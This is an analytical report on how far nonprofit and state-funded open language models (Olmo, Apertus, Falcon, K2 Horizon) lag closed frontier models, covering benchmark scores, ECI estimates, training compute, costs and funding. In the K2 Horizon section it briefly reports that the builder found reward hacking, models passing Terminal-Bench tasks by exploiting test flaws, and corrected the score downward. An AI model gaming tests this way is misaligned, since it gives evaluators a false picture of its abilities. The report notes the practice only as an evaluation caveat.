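The Swiss universities' Apertus 70B came out in September 2025, six months after OLMo 2 32B. It has more than twice as many parameters but scored lower than OLMo 2 on all 16 of Ai2's benchmarks. If closed models reached Apertus's level no later than they reached OLMo 2's, Apertus trailed them by at least six months more than OLMo 2 did. Its lag was then at least 18 months measured from the end of GPT-4's lead, or at least 30 months measured from GPT-4's release. Ai2 builds rival models and chose mostly English-language tests, which put a model designed for more than a thousand languages at a disadvantage. But the gap in mathematics and science is too large for the choice of tests to explain all of it.

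There is even less evidence about how far Stanford's Marin trails the frontier. Ettinger and colleagues report that the Olmo 3 base models, which have had no post-training, outperform Marin's. Neither they nor any independent evaluator gives a score that could be used to compare Marin with a closed model.

Little arrived in 2026 to shorten these lags. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) dates the release of Apertus's successor to 14 July. The model has 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions, and the Swiss AI Initiative lists image input and reasoning among its features, but no comparable benchmark score has appeared. On 9 October, Ai2 said its next Olmo was still in pre-training. It will build on Olmo Hybrid, an experimental design that matched Olmo 3 7B on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens.

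Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented five base models on 30 November, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. They are meant for studying how language models learn, and nobody would expect them to compete with a frontier model.

| Model | Builder | Release | Parameters | GPQA, independent test | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | | |
| OLMo 2 32B | Ai2 | March 2025 | 32 billion | | 8 to 24 months |
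| Apertus 70B | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre | September 2025 | 70 billion | | At least 18 to 30 months, by way of OLMo 2 |
| Marin | Stanford | 2025 | | | |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Ai2 | November 2025 | 32 billion | 61% | |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Ai2 | December 2025 | 32 billion | 59% | At least 11 months, by way of Qwen 3 |
| Apertus v1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | July 2026 | 8 and 70 billion | | |
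| Olmicro | Ai2 | November 2026 | Up to 2.7 billion | | |

The 61% for Olmo 3 comes from Artificial Analysis, as reported in LLMBase's *Olmo 3 32B Think*. Empty cells mean that no usable score exists.

A builder's lag is also smallest at release, and it grows by a month every month until the next release. Nonprofits go longer between major models than companies do. By the end of November 2026, Olmo 3.1 was almost a year old. If closed models had reached its level 11 months before it came out, its abilities were by then nearly two years behind the frontier. Abu Dhabi's state-funded K2 Horizon, released in September 2026, is much more recent.

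### Why they fall behind, apart from money

Training compute alone doesn't explain how well these models perform. The Swiss model Apertus was trained with almost five times as much compute as OLMo 2 32B but was weaker, at least on Ai2's tests. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Ai2 gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for OLMo 2 32B.

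The training data may be part of the reason. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask automated crawlers to stay away. According to a summary of *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the Apertus technical report, the team applied these opt-outs retroactively, removing pages that had been collected before the owner opted out. The team also filtered out personal information and toxic text, and took steps to stop the model from memorising its sources.

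A company that keeps its training data secret runs less risk of anyone finding out what is in it. Lambert writes that the legal risks of full openness rule out some kinds of training data. He has also heard several times that frontier companies couldn't publish their data without weakening their models or taking on too much legal risk. Nobody seems to have measured how much the Swiss filters weakened Apertus, though, and its training also had to cover 1,811 languages.

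The size of these models is partly a choice. Lambert notes that researchers can fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, though slowly. A model ten times larger would be stronger but of little use to most university groups. BLOOM had more than five times as many parameters as any Olmo model since. But Lambert concedes in *Farewell Ai2*, which he wrote for Interconnects on leaving the institute in 2026, that the Olmo models were far from the frontier even among models of their size.

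In autumn 2024, Lambert's team at Ai2 published Tülu 3, a post-training project that introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Reasoning models depend heavily on it. Ai2 had a version of this key technique before DeepSeek released R1, but Lambert says Ai2 reacted too slowly to reasoning models. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview, and Ai2 released Olmo 3 Think 14 months after it.

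Ai2 had wanted to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025, and missing that date added four or five months to the lag. The delay let the team train a bigger model, which Lambert thinks turned out well.

Olmo 3.1 shows that some of the remaining improvement took little compute. Ai2 resumed reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, about 8% of the GPU time it had counted for the original 32B model. The score rose by more than five points on AIME and more than 20 on IFBench. Ai2 could only do this because it already had a working training system, and the extra training didn't help everywhere, since the independently measured GPQA score fell slightly. Still, a builder that stops training early to meet a release date will look weaker than it is.

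Fully open developers also have to prepare, publish and maintain data, code and checkpoints that a company would keep to itself. They tend to start late because they often set out to reproduce a result that someone else has already shown to be possible. In *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert judges that fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been, and falling further behind. He mentions agent training as one area where other laboratories are moving fast.

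This seems to conflict with his March 2025 argument that small budgets make fully open models look further behind than they are, and that with similar resources the gap on standard academic benchmarks would be quite small. The two statements are compatible if the March 2025 one applies mainly to pre-training, where OLMo 2 kept up with Gemma 3. Since then, a larger share of progress has come from post-training, where the nonprofits lack experience as well as chips, so more money would help only after a delay.

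### Builders that don't aim at the frontier

One could object that these builders never aimed to match the frontier, so the lag is the wrong way to judge them. In its November announcement, Ai2 described its purpose as making research widely accessible, and pointed to outside researchers who had used its models to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. Lambert considers Ai2's best work research infrastructure. Google has reproduced the Olmo 3 7B training run on its own chips, a kind of success that capability indexes don't measure. Apertus's builders wanted a lawful, multilingual model, and BLOOM's wanted one for languages that had never had a model of that size.

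The objection is right about Olmicro and BLOOM, and I would say mostly right about Apertus.

It is less convincing for Olmo 3. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, published at the launch, that fully open models have to be competitive and can't just replicate models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Olmo 3.1 was about level with a model of its own size that was more than seven months old, a wider gap than Ai2 was aiming for.

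The lag reflects only the models these builders have published, and they could probably train better ones. The Swiss team had far more compute than Ai2 used for OLMo 2, but Ai2 had the better training recipe. Ai2 publishes its recipes, so the Swiss team is free to use them, and a model that combined Ai2's recipe with the Swiss team's compute should trail the frontier by less than either builder's models did in 2025. The drafters of an agreement about the models people can download today can rely on the observed lag. If the agreement is meant to last for years, they need to know what these builders could train if a funder asked them to, and compute is a better guide to that than past scores.

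## How close have state-funded builders come to the frontier?

TII and IFM, the two state-funded institutes in Abu Dhabi, have both tried to build models near the frontier. TII trailed the best closed models by six to nine months with Falcon 180B in 2023, and IFM trailed them by about a year with K2 Horizon in 2026. Each model scored about 15 points below the best closed model at the time on the ECI. In early 2026, the best open models from companies were about 8 points below the best closed model.

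### Falcon 180B

TII released Falcon 180B, one of the largest models of its day, on 6 September 2023. It has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that TII's engineers began writing their own training software in August 2022, 13 months before the release, and started training the first Falcon models that December. For the largest model, they rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips at a time from Amazon's cloud. The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023) gives a total of about 7 million GPU hours, equivalent to running all 4,096 chips for ten weeks.

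Falcon 180B is open-weight but not fully open. TII published 600 billion of the 5 trillion tokens in its web dataset, and the licence restricts commercial use. For the previous model, Falcon 40B, TII at first asked businesses for 10% of their revenue from the model once that passed $1 million, but later switched to a permissive licence.

Almazrouei and colleagues called Falcon 180B one of the three best language models in the world, along with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. They based the comparison with PaLM 2 Large on older language tests, on which Falcon averaged 77.1% and Google's model 77.5%. TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World's Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023) made a slightly stronger claim, ranking the model "just behind" GPT-4.

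The results against OpenAI's models are less flattering. All the scores below are percentages, and those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from OpenAI.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Falcon 180B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 81.6 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 85.5 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 85.2 | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.0 | 70.6 | 86.5 |

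Falcon nearly matched GPT-4 on one test of common sense but was barely ahead of GPT-3.5 on general knowledge. It trailed GPT-4 by even more in mathematics, which the PaLM comparison did not test. On GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren, Falcon scored 54% (Epoch AI, *Falcon-180B*) and GPT-4 scored 92% (Epoch AI, *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*).

The tie with PaLM 2 Large is also less exact than it looks, because the wording of a prompt could change a score by far more than the 0.4 points between the two models. Falcon's score on ARC Challenge rose from 63.7% to 83.5% when Almazrouei and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt. They did not list the answers for the comparison with PaLM 2 Large, so it was fair, but it couldn't have shown which of two models that close was better. Their main comparisons also left out Anthropic's Claude 2, which had come out in July.

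Epoch's retrospective scores put Falcon 180B lower than third. Its page on the model gives an ECI of 107, sixth among the 23 models that Epoch tracks from before or at that date. GPT-4 has 122 on the same scale, so the score gap was 15 points. (Epoch has also published a score of 126 for GPT-4, but that comes from another edition of the index, in which Falcon's score is higher too.)

That other edition, which Epoch AI compiled on 1 September 2026, includes more models and gives 90% intervals:

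| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 119.5 | 113.4–123.8 |
| PaLM 2 Large | Google | May 2023 | 114.7 | 106.0–127.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 113.6 | 106.0–117.5 |
| Falcon 180B | TII | September 2023 | 111.7 | 103.6–118.6 |

In this edition, eight models released before TII's Falcon score higher than it, including two versions of GPT-4 and two of Claude. The claim that Falcon is near PaLM 2 Large holds up, since the three-point gap is well within the error. But the claim that it is just behind GPT-4 is wrong, because the top of Falcon's interval is below the bottom of GPT-4's. If we rank only the best model from each developer that trained its own models from scratch, TII was a close fifth in the world, which is still remarkable for a government research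 centre.

Falcon looks much closer to the frontier when measured by time lag than by score gap. GPT-4, the first closed model in the table to score above Falcon, came out less than six months before it. But the table starts in January 2023, so it omits the original GPT-3.5, which had powered ChatGPT since November 2022 and was probably about as capable as Falcon. Counting from ChatGPT's release gives a lag of nine months. Both figures make Falcon look closer than it was, because GPT-4 was so far ahead of everything before it. The frontier rose by only 6 points a year until the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that pace, a gap of 14 or 15 points equals more than two years of progress.

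Falcon was much closer to the best open models from companies. It was slightly ahead of Llama 2, which Meta had released seven weeks earlier, in Hugging Face's ranking of open models and slightly behind it on the ECI. But to reach that level, TII used four times as much computing power as Meta and trained a model two and a half times the size.

### What TII did next

Other developers soon matched Falcon 180B with much smaller models. Three weeks later, the French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B, which has about a twenty-fifth of Falcon's parameters and runs on a good laptop. In the September 2026 edition of the ECI, Mistral 7B scores 111.8, a tenth of a point more than Falcon. The edition behind Epoch's model pages puts Falcon four points ahead. TII's model was very expensive to build but had little advantage over Mistral 7B in either edition.

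Epoch AI gives one later TII model, Falcon 2 11B from May 2024, a score of 109.1. That is almost three points below Falcon 180B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. Closed models had meanwhile improved a little, with that spring's version of GPT-4 Turbo scoring 127.6, so the score gap grew to more than 18 points. The time lag grew to at least 14 months, since GPT-4 had passed 109.1 in March 2023.

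TII has kept to smaller models since. The largest Falcon 3 model, from December 2024, has 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1 model, from May 2025, has 34 billion.

TII most likely moved to smaller models because few people could use Falcon 180B. Almazrouei and colleagues note that it typically needs a dedicated server, such as one with eight A100 chips, while Falcon 7B runs on consumer hardware. TII said that more than 12 million developers had adopted the first Falcon models, which were small enough for many of them to run. An institute that wants its models widely used gets more from a good 10-billion-parameter model than from a large one that is out of date within months. Cost must have mattered too, because GPT-4 had reportedly taken four to five times as much training compute as Falcon 180B, and matching its successors would have taken even more.

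TII may well be able to train a stronger model than it has published. In 2023 it had the engineers, the software and government money, but it seems to have decided that being near the frontier wasn't worth the cost. Its funders could reverse that decision.

### From K2-V2 to K2 Horizon

The emirate's other builder, IFM, wants to keep up with the strongest open models. *K2-V2* (2025), IFM's paper on its earlier 70-billion-parameter model, argues that an open model must also be strong, because researchers learn little from experiments on a weak one. The lag behind the frontier is therefore a fairer test of IFM than of builders that mainly want to provide research tools.

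IFM trained K2-V2 on about 12 trillion tokens and released it in December 2025. IFM calls it the strongest fully open model and claims that it outperforms Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and approaches Qwen3-235B, which have ECI scores of 129 and 140. Closed models first reached those scores in June and December 2024. If IFM's claim is right, K2-V2 trailed the closed models by 12 to 18 months.

Middle East AI News lists a reasoning model built on it, K2 Think V2, in January 2026. K2 Horizon followed on 3 September, 16 months after the university in Abu Dhabi set up IFM. Its researchers had already been publishing fully open models and datasets under the LLM360 initiative since 2023.

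K2 Horizon is a family of six models. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters and can run on a watch, according to the university's announcement. The largest, which is the relevant one for comparison with the frontier, has 375 billion, of which 23 billion are active. IFM calls the family the largest fully open release in history, though on the largest model's Hugging Face page, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, it promised the data, intermediate checkpoints and training code for later.

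IFM compared the largest model with three closed models and four open-weight ones, of which Zhipu's GLM 5.2 is the strongest. The table gives percentages for some of the 18 tests.

| Test | K2 Horizon | GLM 5.2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 75.7 | 80.5 |
| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
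| SciCode (scientific programming) | 42.7 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 50.1 | 53.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.5 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 16.9 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual accuracy) | 23.0 | 24.0 | 43.0 | 45.0 | 40.0 |

K2 Horizon does best at tasks that involve tools and worst at hard science. It beat GLM 5.2 on Toolathlon and came close to it on several other tests of office work and automation, but solved less than half as many physics problems. It also recalls fewer facts than the closed models. However, it gives false answers far less often than the two GPT models, scoring 74.7% for avoiding them, against 7% for Luna and 10% for Terra.

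K2 Horizon's Terminal-Bench score of 70.2% is slightly too high. IFM checked its own runs for reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task, and corrected the score to 66.9%. If the other models' scores also include passes from reward hacking, the corrected score makes K2 Horizon look slightly worse by comparison than it is. Even the uncorrected score was lower than those of GLM 5.2 and all three closed models.

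IFM's description of K2 Horizon as competitive with closed frontier models is generous. K2 Horizon beat GLM 5.2 on three of the 17 tests with scores for both, and GPT-5.6 Luna on four of 17. Luna is the weakest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and neither GPT-5.6 Terra nor Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was its developer's best. These three closed models score between 156 and 159 on the ECI, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, all released before K2 Horizon, score between 161 and 163.

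IFM's other claim, that K2 Horizon matches or beats open models up to 2.6 times its size, is better supported. K2 Horizon beat Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from the American company Thinking Machines, on 13 of the 18 tests. It also beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on 16 of 17 tests and tied on the other. A noncommercial builder has therefore overtaken large open-weight models from at least two companies, which is further than any of the nonprofits got in 2025.

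However, a model's size is a poor guide to its strength. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B came out a few weeks before the 375-billion-parameter K2 Horizon and has a fourteenth of its parameters. Hugging Face's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* includes IFM's own comparison of its 32-billion-parameter model with Qwen. Qwen scored higher on every test shown, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it got 79.8% to the IFM model's 36.6%. Those Qwen scores are also higher than the larger K2 Horizon's on five of the six tests, all but CritPt.

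The smaller K2 Horizon still shows how fast noncommercial models are improving. It scored 82.3% on GPQA Diamond in IFM's tests, while Ai2's Olmo 3.1, a model of the same size from nine months earlier, scored 59% in an independent test.

### How far behind is K2 Horizon?

The Artificial Analysis index gives only a minimum for the gap. K2 Horizon scored 47, according to reports at its launch. A few weeks earlier, on 17 August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had noted scores of 53 for GLM 5.2 and 52 for GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 27B, probably on the same version of the index. Claude Opus 5, the leader that month, scored 63. This suggests K2 Horizon was about 16 points behind the best closed model and 6 behind GLM 5.2.

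On this index, K2 Horizon scored lower than GLM 5.2, which was level with GPT-5.4, a closed model from 5 March. Closed models had therefore passed K2 Horizon's level by that date, so it trailed them by at least six months.

The score of 47 no longer appears on the firm's own page. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* now gives the model 31 points, without naming the version of the index. The lower score doesn't mean that K2 Horizon got worse. According to Raschka (2026), who tracks these scores in a gallery of model designs, version 5.0 of the index replaced version 4.3.2 around 1 November. Changes in the new version include the use of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a harder selection of CritPt problems. Comparing the 31 with GLM 5.2's 53 would widen the gap between the two models from 6 points to 22.

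Epoch's September table was compiled two days too early to include K2 Horizon, but it has scores for the models that IFM chose as rivals, and these allow a rough estimate:

1. K2 Horizon beat MiniMax-M3, which has an ECI of 147.8, on 10 of 18 tests, and Inkling, which has 148.7, on 13 of 18. Its own ECI is therefore probably at least 148.
2. It lost to GLM 5.2, which has 152.0, on 14 of 17 tests. Its ECI is therefore probably no more than 152.
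3. The first closed model above 148 was GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. The first above 152 was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025.
4. K2 Horizon came out 13 months after GPT-5 and nine and a half months after Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag was somewhere between the two.

IFM chose the tests, and many of them measure tool use, K2 Horizon's strongest area. Epoch's index covers a wider range, so the longer figure may be more accurate, and a lag of about a year is a reasonable estimate.

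The score gap was also wide. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day as K2 Horizon, and Epoch AI's *Models* gives it an ECI of 166, between 14 and 18 points above the estimate for K2 Horizon. The GPT-6 Astra score comes from a slightly later edition than the others, but the scores of models that appear in both editions differ by less than a point. Raising a model's ECI from 150 to 165 would lift its expected score on WeirdML from 59% to 83%.

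### Is the distance shrinking?

All four models from Abu Dhabi can be placed on the ECI, though two can be placed only by using their rivals' scores. The last column measures time from the date a company first released an open-weight model of the same ability.

| Model | Release | ECI | Gap to best closed model | Lag behind closed models | Lag behind companies' open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
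| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 112 | 14–15 points | 6–9 months | 7 weeks |
| Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | 109 | 18–19 points | 14–17 months | 14 months |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 129–140 (estimate) | 15–26 points | 12–18 months | 11–15 months |
| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | 148–152 (estimate) | 14–18 points | 9.5–13 months | 2.5–7 months |

The lags haven't fallen steadily. Falcon 180B had an unusually short lag, but TII's next model was much further behind because TII had stopped trying to match the frontier. IFM then cut its lag between K2-V2 and K2 Horizon, but the two ranges overlap, both rely on IFM's own tests, and two models are too few to show a trend.

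Falcon 180B still has the shortest lag of the four, but that is due more to the weakness of most closed models in 2023 than to TII's ability. Almost all of them were far below GPT-4, and Falcon only had to keep up with those. A better measure is how long noncommercial builders took to match the best closed model of a given date. The earliest well-documented match for GPT-4 is Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, after 24 months. The earliest match for GPT-5 is K2 Horizon, after 13 months, if its true ECI is at least 150, which is in the middle of the estimated range.

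On this measure, the delay has almost halved while progress at the frontier has sped up. The same score gap therefore represents less time than it used to. Fifteen points took two and a half years at the 2023 pace but takes about 13 months at the current pace of 14 points a year.

This is the best evidence that state-funded builders are catching up, but it has weaknesses. Ai2 is a nonprofit with a much smaller budget than IFM, so part of the improvement comes from comparing builders with different budgets. OLMo 2 also had only 32 billion parameters, and a state could perhaps have matched GPT-4 much sooner if TII had kept building large models after Falcon 180B. K2 Horizon also relied on other developers' work, since IFM trained it partly on synthetic data, which is text generated by other AI models.

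State-funded builders have lost ground since 2023 to the companies that publish open weights. Falcon 180B was about level with Llama 2, then one of the strongest open models. When IFM released K2 Horizon, the best open model in Epoch's table was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with an ECI of 157, five to nine points above K2 Horizon. Since the autumn of 2023, anyone who wants the most capable model they can download has had no reason to choose a noncommercial one.

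Shanghai AI Laboratory might be a third case. Its InternLM-20B came out twelve days after Falcon 180B and has the same ECI, 111.7, with a ninth of the parameters. In early 2026 the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a model of about a trillion parameters for scientific work, well over twice the size of K2 Horizon. Epoch's table has no score for it, so its lag can't be calculated the same way. A specialised model could also be much closer to the frontier in chemistry or biology than it is overall, which a general index would not show.

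The evidence for state-funded builders comes mostly from one small country with an unusual willingness to pay. TII and IFM are separate institutes, but both depend on Abu Dhabi's ambition to be a centre of AI. TII took 13 months to get from its first training code to Falcon 180B, and IFM took 16 months to get from its founding to K2 Horizon. Both models rivalled those of large companies. Other governments could presumably do the same if they paid for the chips and hired people with the right experience. A state-funded builder that looks far behind today, or doesn't exist yet, could therefore come within about a year of the frontier before even a two- or three-year agreement runs out.

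## How much computing power can nonprofits and states pay for?

Noncommercial builders have used 1 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train their largest models, a third or less of what OpenAI probably used for GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023. Nonprofits can't afford much more than that. Several states could, because they own machines that could complete a far larger training run in three months, but they divide the machines' time among many projects.

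### Estimating training compute

Open developers usually publish the size of a model and the number of tokens it trained on. A common rule turns these two numbers into training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

To make a prediction, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion = 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

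For the largest K2 Horizon model, Xing gives 23.59 billion active parameters and 15.1 trillion tokens of pre-training, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Mid-training on another 1.9 trillion tokens, from longer and more carefully chosen documents, brings the total to 2.4 × 10^24. vLLM's *IFM/K2-Horizon-375B*, a guide to running the model, counts 26.67 billion active parameters because it includes the layers that convert words to numbers and back. That count would raise the total to 2.7 × 10^24.

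The compute for Olmo 3 can be estimated from chip time instead. Ai2 used 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for about 56 days. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes that training achieves 40% of a chip's peak. Multiplying these figures gives 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The 56 days also covered evaluation and post-training, which use chips less efficiently, so the true figure is probably closer to the 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of OLMo 2 32B.

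The table compares these models with two from Moonshot and three closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the figures for the closed models and Kimi K2.5, and it labels its GPT-5 and Grok 4 estimates speculative. The token counts for K2 Horizon include mid-training.

| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | 32 billion | | 1–2 |
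| K2 Horizon 375B | IFM | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 |
| Falcon 180B | TII | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 |
| K2 Horizon 32B | IFM | 32.2 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | | | 5.8 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | | | 21 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | | | 66 |
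| Grok 4 | xAI | | | 500 |

The builders' technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives the figure for Apertus, which is slightly higher than the 6.3 × 10^24 calculated from the rule. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the token and parameter counts for Kimi K2.

The rule leaves out experiments, reinforcement learning and failed training. IFM's engineers rolled the largest K2 Horizon model back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times during pre-training, after sudden jumps in its error rate. The largest rollback discarded about 1% of the run. The rule also leaves out the computing power, possibly a large amount, used to generate the roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens in IFM's training data.

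### Far behind closed companies, close to open ones

Training Falcon 180B took a little less than a fifth of the compute used for GPT-4, but IFM trained its largest K2 Horizon model with about 1/27 of the compute Epoch estimates for GPT-5 and 1/200 of what Epoch estimates for Grok 4. By this measure, the gap with the leading closed models has grown at least fivefold in three years.

The gap may have grown more than that, because GPT-5 and Grok 4 were both over a year old when K2 Horizon came out. Compute estimates for newer closed models are scarce, and Epoch's May 2026 table has none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year from 2018 to 2024. Extending that trend from GPT-4 would put the largest runs of September 2026 at around 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than a thousand times K2 Horizon's compute. But while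 the trend fits Grok 4 well, it predicts ten times Epoch's figure for GPT-5, so it is not a reliable guide to how much compute a particular company used.

A model trained with less compute can also be just as capable. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used about seven and a half times the compute of GPT-5, but gives it a lower ECI, 147 against 150. K2 Horizon's ability is probably in the same range as theirs. Its builders worked a year later and had better methods, so they got more out of each operation.

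The gap in training compute between noncommercial developers and companies that publish open weights is small. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took between 4.2 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 used 2.4 times as much compute as K2 Horizon, and the original Kimi K2 only about 1.2 times as much. The Swiss universities used more compute for Apertus than the companies used for any of these models, but Apertus is much weaker. So the size of the final run can't be the main reason why noncommercial models trail Chinese companies' models. The companies may use more compute for experiments and post-training, which these figures mostly exclude.

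IFM could also have trained a larger model with the compute it had. It trained six K2 Horizon models, which by the rule took about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Half of that went into the 32-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token and so took almost twice as much compute to train as the flagship. A single model trained with the whole total would have used nearly four times the flagship's compute, and more than Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5.

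Even then, the run would have stayed under 10^25 FLOP, the compute threshold in the legislation Anthropic proposed in June 2026. No noncommercial model in the table reaches that threshold. An agreement that applies only above it would exclude all of these builders, even if they had billions in revenue. It would also exclude most of the open-weight companies.

### What a run costs

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that Ai2's 56 days of computing cost $2.75 million, assuming each H100 rents for $2 an hour. For comparison, they cite DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3. The extra training for Olmo 3.1 would cost about $0.2 million at the same hourly rate.

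At 40% of its peak, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour. This gives a rough price for a run of any size:

| Run | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | H100-hours | Rent at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 375B | 2.4 | 1.7 million | $3 million |
| All six K2 Horizon models | 9.2 | 6.5 million | $13 million |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 15 million | $29 million |
| GPT-5 | 66 | 46 million | $93 million |
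| Grok 4 | 500 | 350 million | $700 million |

These are the prices of repeating each run on H100s, and they are probably too low. This method predicts 4.7 million GPU-hours for Apertus 70B, but the Swiss team needed about 6 million. Projects also use far more chip time than their final runs take. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports roughly 2 million GPU-hours of logged training for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, while the project's total allocation was 9 million. Some production training is missing from the logs, so the true ratio of allocation to training is below 4.5, but a builder should still expect to pay several times the price of its final run, plus salaries.

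In August 2025, the nonprofit Ai2 (2025) announced its largest known award, $152 million for a five-year project to build open models for scientific research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the American government's main funder of basic science, is providing $75 million, and Nvidia is providing $77 million. The money has to cover new hardware and also supports work at four universities.

Ai2 could use the award to rent chips for one run the size of GPT-5's and have about $60 million left. If it spent the whole award on chips, it would have none left for staff or experiments until 2030. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost more than four times the award. Spread over five years, the award comes to $30 million a year, enough for several models like Olmo 3 but not for a serious attempt at a frontier model.

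### Ai2 loses its frontier researchers

Ai2's leaders reached a similar conclusion in 2026. On 12 March the institute announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing power. Hilf called such work "really hard" to do inside a nonprofit and said the board had to consider whether keeping pace with those companies was the best use of charitable money.

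Later that month, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi for its Superintelligence team, along with former Ai2 chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht and senior researchers Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had co-led OLMo and helped lead the project that the NSF and Nvidia are funding. Krishna had led Ai2's work on models that handle images.

Anonymous sources told GeekWire that money was part of the reason. They said that Ai2's main backer, the $3.1 billion Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing its general annual grant with funding for individual proposals, which would probably favour applied work. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still developing its strategies. Even with the fund's support, renting chips for one training run the size of Grok 4's would use up more than a fifth of its endowment.

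Ai2 is still training its next Olmo. Hilf said in March that work on the models would continue, that all programmes planned for 2026 were fully funded and that the $152 million award was safe. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a technical report from November, describes how to use Ai2's training software for mixture-of-experts models, the design behind K2 Horizon's flagship and most of the leading Chinese models. The tests used only 32 chips, though of a much newer type than the H100. Ai2 seems to be trying to get more from its budget, but the size of its next model is hard to infer from these tests.

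### What states own and what they allot

Governments and universities used to own most of the world's capacity for training AI. In a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers compiled by Pilz and colleagues, their share of total performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to 15% in early 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to 80%. Machines with both kinds of owner make up the rest.

The performance of leading public-sector machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, while the performance of companies' leading machines grew by a factor of 2.7. By March 2025 the largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. If both trends have continued, the figure is now about 12%.

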